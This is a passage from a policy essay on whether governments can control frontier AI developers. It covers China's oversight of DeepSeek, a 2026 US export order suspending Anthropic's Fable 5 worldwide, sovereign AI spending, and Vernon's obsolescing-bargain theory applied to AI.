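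The Chinese case fits both the cooperation and dependence explanations and does little to distinguish them. Beijing gets most of what it wants from developers that have strong reasons to comply, and it may also doubt that officials could run a laboratory as well as Liang does. The evidence from 2026 fits the step-by-step account better than the American record does, since travel limits spread from staff to their families and export registration began before the rules were final. However, the draft rules promised automatic licences, and state investors bought shares in DeepSeek without any reported change in who runs it. Much of this evidence also comes from one company, DeepSeek, whose founder was rich enough to refuse outside money for years and to set unusual terms when he finally took it.

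## Countries without a frontier developer

Most governments outside the United States and China rent frontier AI from a foreign company. They could nationalize at most its local office, so private control is largely not their choice. The Chinese government can leave DeepSeek in private hands and still decide whether its engineers may travel, but Brazil and Belgium have no such power over DeepSeek or OpenAI. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government AI projects, puts 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI in the United States and China. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025.

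Britain is a partial exception. DeepMind began in London, and the British government did not stop Google from buying it in 2014, when few officials anywhere thought of AI as strategic. That may explain the sale, but not why Britain hasn't taken control of the company since. Many of Google DeepMind's researchers still work in London, but Google owns the computers and the models, and it could move the work abroad if a British government tried to take it over.

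### What the Fable 5 order meant abroad

Foreign users of an American model depend on both the company and the US government, which can order the company to stop serving them. The dependence on the government was mostly theoretical until 12 June 2026, when an export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. Anthropic's older models stayed available, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

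Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, but Britain did not get an exemption from the ban on the model. Stan (2026), in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*, reported that Washington gave an exemption "zero chance". *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (The Next Web, 2026) lists NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, among the bodies that lost access. The EU took the matter up with the White House because Anthropic could not lift the ban.

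Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses using the models through the big cloud platforms also lost access at the same moment, usually with no claim under their contracts.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let listed "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), these were mainly large American firms and government agencies, and the exemption included their foreign employees. A French engineer at a listed American company could therefore use the model before the French government could. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

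An analysis from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that this was not a "kill switch" aimed at Europe, because Americans also lost access to the models and export control was probably the only legal tool available. That is a fair reading of the motive, but Americans could lobby or sue their own government, while foreign governments could only ask for access. The first exemptions also favoured American institutions.

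The direct damage was modest, because the ban was short and customers could fall back on older Claude models or OpenAI. Many politicians still took the ban as a warning. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said nobody had done anything wrong but that Canada would be wrong not to "build out and diversify", according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) calls the episode a step towards making such cut-offs normal.

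In September, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 first to vetted American organizations and did not let AISI test it before release, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language article relaying press reports. OpenAI gave AISI early access to its Astra model around the same time. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold access, but nobody had confirmed it, and Anthropic declined to comment. If the report is right, British officials did not know whether to complain to the company or to the US government.

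### What governments have paid for

The usual response is a "sovereign AI" project, which CNAS defines as a government-backed effort, tied to national strategic interests, to build domestic computing, models or data. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counted 184 such projects in 67 countries by the middle of 2026, up from one in January 2023. The money is much more concentrated, with ten countries accounting for about 90 percent of the disclosed total and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds.

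The table shows some of the main programmes. The sums are not comparable because some are budgets and others are targets that include private money.

| Place | Programme | Sum | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol | £225 million | In full service July 2025 |
| Britain | Twentyfold increase in public AI computing by 2030 | About £1 billion promised | June 2025 |
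| European Union | InvestAI, including four or five "gigafactories" | €200 billion target | February 2025 |
| India | IndiaAI Mission | About $1.25 billion | March 2024 |
| United Arab Emirates | AI investment at home and abroad | About $148 billion, reportedly | Since early 2024 |
| Saudi Arabia | HUMAIN, a state AI company | Over $100 billion planned | Founded May 2025 |

Britain's programme is for researchers, much like NAIRR in the United States. Isambard-AI has about 5,400 Nvidia chips, enough for serious academic work but far too few for a frontier model. The European plan is larger, with about 100,000 chips at each gigafactory. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with Colossus 2, the data centre of Elon Musk's SpaceX, which has about 550,000. Europe would have to import the chips, and its industry pays roughly twice the American price for electricity.

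The EU has also turned to law, proposing the Cloud and AI Development Act in June. The act aims to stop Europe's access to strategically important AI from depending on foreign states, according to Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026). A law can steer public contracts towards European suppliers, but it cannot make the US government allow a model to be exported. The EU's AI Act lets the EU keep a model off the European market, but it does not help the EU obtain one that the US is withholding.

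In April 2025 India's government picked the start-up Sarvam to build a national model and gave it the use of 4,096 Nvidia chips for six months. Sarvam's models, trained on Indian languages, appeared at the government's AI summit in Delhi in February 2026. Kalash mentions reports that the government might take a small stake in Sarvam in return for its support. If it does, India will have more leverage over Sarvam than Washington would have over OpenAI with a similar stake, because Sarvam needs the government's computing power. But India would be gaining influence over a company well short of the frontier.

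### The Gulf states own their developers

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are the clearest cases of state ownership. The Saudi sovereign wealth fund owns HUMAIN, and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body of the Abu Dhabi government, develops the Falcon models. MGX, Abu Dhabi's state-backed investor and a partner in Stargate, has bought shares in OpenAI and xAI. Both governments founded their own developers and bought minority stakes in others, without seizing any company.

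Falcon came closest to the frontier in September 2023. Its largest version, with 180 billion parameters, scored between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in its developers' comparison, about six months after GPT-4 came out. The institute trained it on Amazon's cloud, so even a state-owned model depended on an American company. Later Falcon models were much smaller, with at most 34 billion parameters in the 2025 generation. CNAS says all the national models trained from scratch "lag far behind the frontier". About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

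The Gulf states have public ownership and money but no frontier model. Their rulers recognized AI's importance early and face no court that would block a takeover or voters who object to public ownership. But these states lack researchers and chips. The best chips require American export licences, and according to Woodward and Rogoyski, the Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in return for a planned five-gigawatt data-centre campus. By contrast, DeepSeek built models near the frontier before it raised any outside money, in China, which has many more AI researchers.

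This is good evidence for the dependence explanation, though the Gulf governments may never have set out to match OpenAI. They have cheap energy and capital, and hosting other people's data centres while holding shares in the leading developers could be the better investment. But if a rich state prefers a small share of OpenAI to a rival of its own, it has probably concluded that it couldn't build one.

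Cooperation with developers is a weaker explanation for countries without a frontier developer. Britain cooperated closely with Anthropic and still lost access, because it needed more than the company's willingness to supply it. Belief in free markets hardly matters either, since a European government that gave it up would still have no frontier developer to nationalize.

### Would the bargain turn in the host's favour?

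Governments have escaped dependence on foreign companies before, most famously in oil. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon used the idea of the "obsolescing bargain" to explain how.

1. Before a foreign company invests, it has the stronger position. The project is risky, the host country lacks money and skills, and the company can go elsewhere. The host offers generous terms.
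2. The company then spends heavily on wells, pipelines or mines that it cannot move. If the project succeeds, the risk is gone and the profits are visible to everyone.
3. Local staff learn the business, and other firms start to offer the same skills and equipment.
4. The old terms now look too generous. The host raises taxes, demands shares or takes the company's assets.

In the takeover rule, *d* is the share of the value that a takeover would destroy, and it falls as know-how spreads. If the value is 100, a takeover costs 5 and the state already has access to half the value, a takeover becomes worthwhile once *d* falls below 0.45.

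Oil followed this path, but slowly. Iran nationalized its oil too early, in 1951. The Western companies refused to ship or sell Iranian oil, and exports collapsed. Britain and the United States backed a coup in 1953, and a foreign consortium then came in to run the industry. By the 1970s, more firms were competing to buy crude and more local engineers knew the work. Iraq nationalized its main foreign oil company in 1972, Venezuela nationalized its industry in 1976, and Saudi Arabia bought Aramco in stages between 1973 and 1980.

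After nationalization, the producing countries still needed outside experts. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* that foreign firms had mostly taught local staff to operate particular machines, while engineering and research stayed abroad. Know-how may therefore have spread less than Vernon assumes in his third step.

AI fits the theory badly because its value doesn't stay where the investment is. A state that seized an oilfield could pump from it for decades, but one that seized a foreign-owned data centre would gain less than the government in jhallard's scenario, which at least got a laboratory. The state would not get the current model unless the weights were stored on the site.

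Matching an existing model also gets cheaper over time, while training a new frontier model gets more expensive. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so matching a frontier model from two years ago takes only an eighth as much. But the cost of a frontier training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, or roughly twelvefold in two years. A developer's bargaining power over any particular model does fade quickly, but the developer then releases a better one and regains the strong position that an oil company held before it drilled.

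Vernon's critics noticed this pattern in other industries. The political scientist Stephen Kobrin found in 1987 that foreign manufacturers in developing countries, unlike mining and oil companies, did not lose bargaining power over time, because a firm whose technology keeps changing has new technology to withhold.

The theory would fit AI better if new models stopped improving much. Know-how would then spread, *d* would fall, and a country with cheap electricity and a few hundred good engineers could run its own system close to the frontier. The country would still need chips, most of which Nvidia designs and a Taiwanese company makes. The oil producers did not have this problem, because the oil was under their own land.

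### Buying sovereignty from the companies

Companies now sell products and services meant to give countries more control over the AI they use. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that "every country needs sovereign AI", which would increase demand for Nvidia's chips. Amazon and Microsoft offer Europe "sovereign" clouds that keep customers' data inside the EU. OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries in 2025 and has planned data centres with partners in Norway and the United Arab Emirates.

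Yew and colleagues think this lets the sellers decide what sovereignty means. They compare the sellers with Aramco, which called its business in Saudi Arabia a partnership in nation-building when it was still American, and with the Iraq Petroleum Company, which foreign oil firms owned. They admit the comparison is imperfect, since oil companies came to buy a resource and AI companies come to sell one. But customers can become tied to the seller in similar ways. Nvidia has trained over 100,000 developers in India, where start-ups build on its models. Its software licences start at $4,500 per chip a year, so licences for a cluster of 100,000 chips would cost $450 million a year at list price, though a government could surely negotiate a discount.

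Tran (2026) explains in *Who Can Change Course?* why leaving a cloud provider is difficult even for a state with clear legal authority. An agency that switches may have to rewrite its applications, move large datasets, rebuild its customized models and retrain its staff, even if the state owns the data center building.

CNAS concludes that national data centres only shift dependence from one layer of American technology to another. More than three-fifths of the projects it tracks have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. CNAS is right about who the suppliers are, but its conclusion leaves out how quickly a supplier can do harm. The June order cut off access to Fable 5 within hours, whereas if Washington stopped selling chips to a country, the chips already there would keep working for years. A national data centre running a downloaded open-weight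 model would have been unaffected by the events of 12 June, so this kind of "sovereign" project does reduce dependence. A European cloud region that rents out a closed American model does not reduce the risk of a sudden cutoff.

A rough calculation shows why a modest fallback can be the sensible purchase. Suppose frontier AI is worth 100 a year to a country, and foreign access fails for 5 percent of the year, about as long as the June ban. A fallback that does half of what the frontier model does is worth 100 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5 a year. A national model that does 90 percent as much is worth 4.5. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of the fallback at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, while the 100,000-chip cluster for the national model would cost $3 billion to $5 billion before any training. The national model would therefore cost at least ten times as much as the fallback for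 less than twice the value.

The answer changes if a cut-off could last for years or come during a war, when the models would be most useful. The answer also depends on the task. Switzerland's publicly developed Apertus is well below the frontier, but the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents better than one of Meta's models. Finding software flaws is much harder for a trailing model. When British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 41 recent vulnerabilities to exploit, it never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did so on about 20. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the gap in ordinary use is smaller.

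Relying on open models also carries political risks. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that European and Asian customers are turning to other suppliers after the ban, and says no country can suddenly forbid the use of an open model. That may be too confident, since Washington was reported in July to be considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, and Beijing's draft export rules would require a licence for the most capable ones. Neither government could delete copies that other countries already had, so Woodward and Rogoyski advise states to store the weights and keep the machines to run them. A country that did so would have a model nobody else could switch off, but the model would fall further behind the frontier every month until someone released a better open one.
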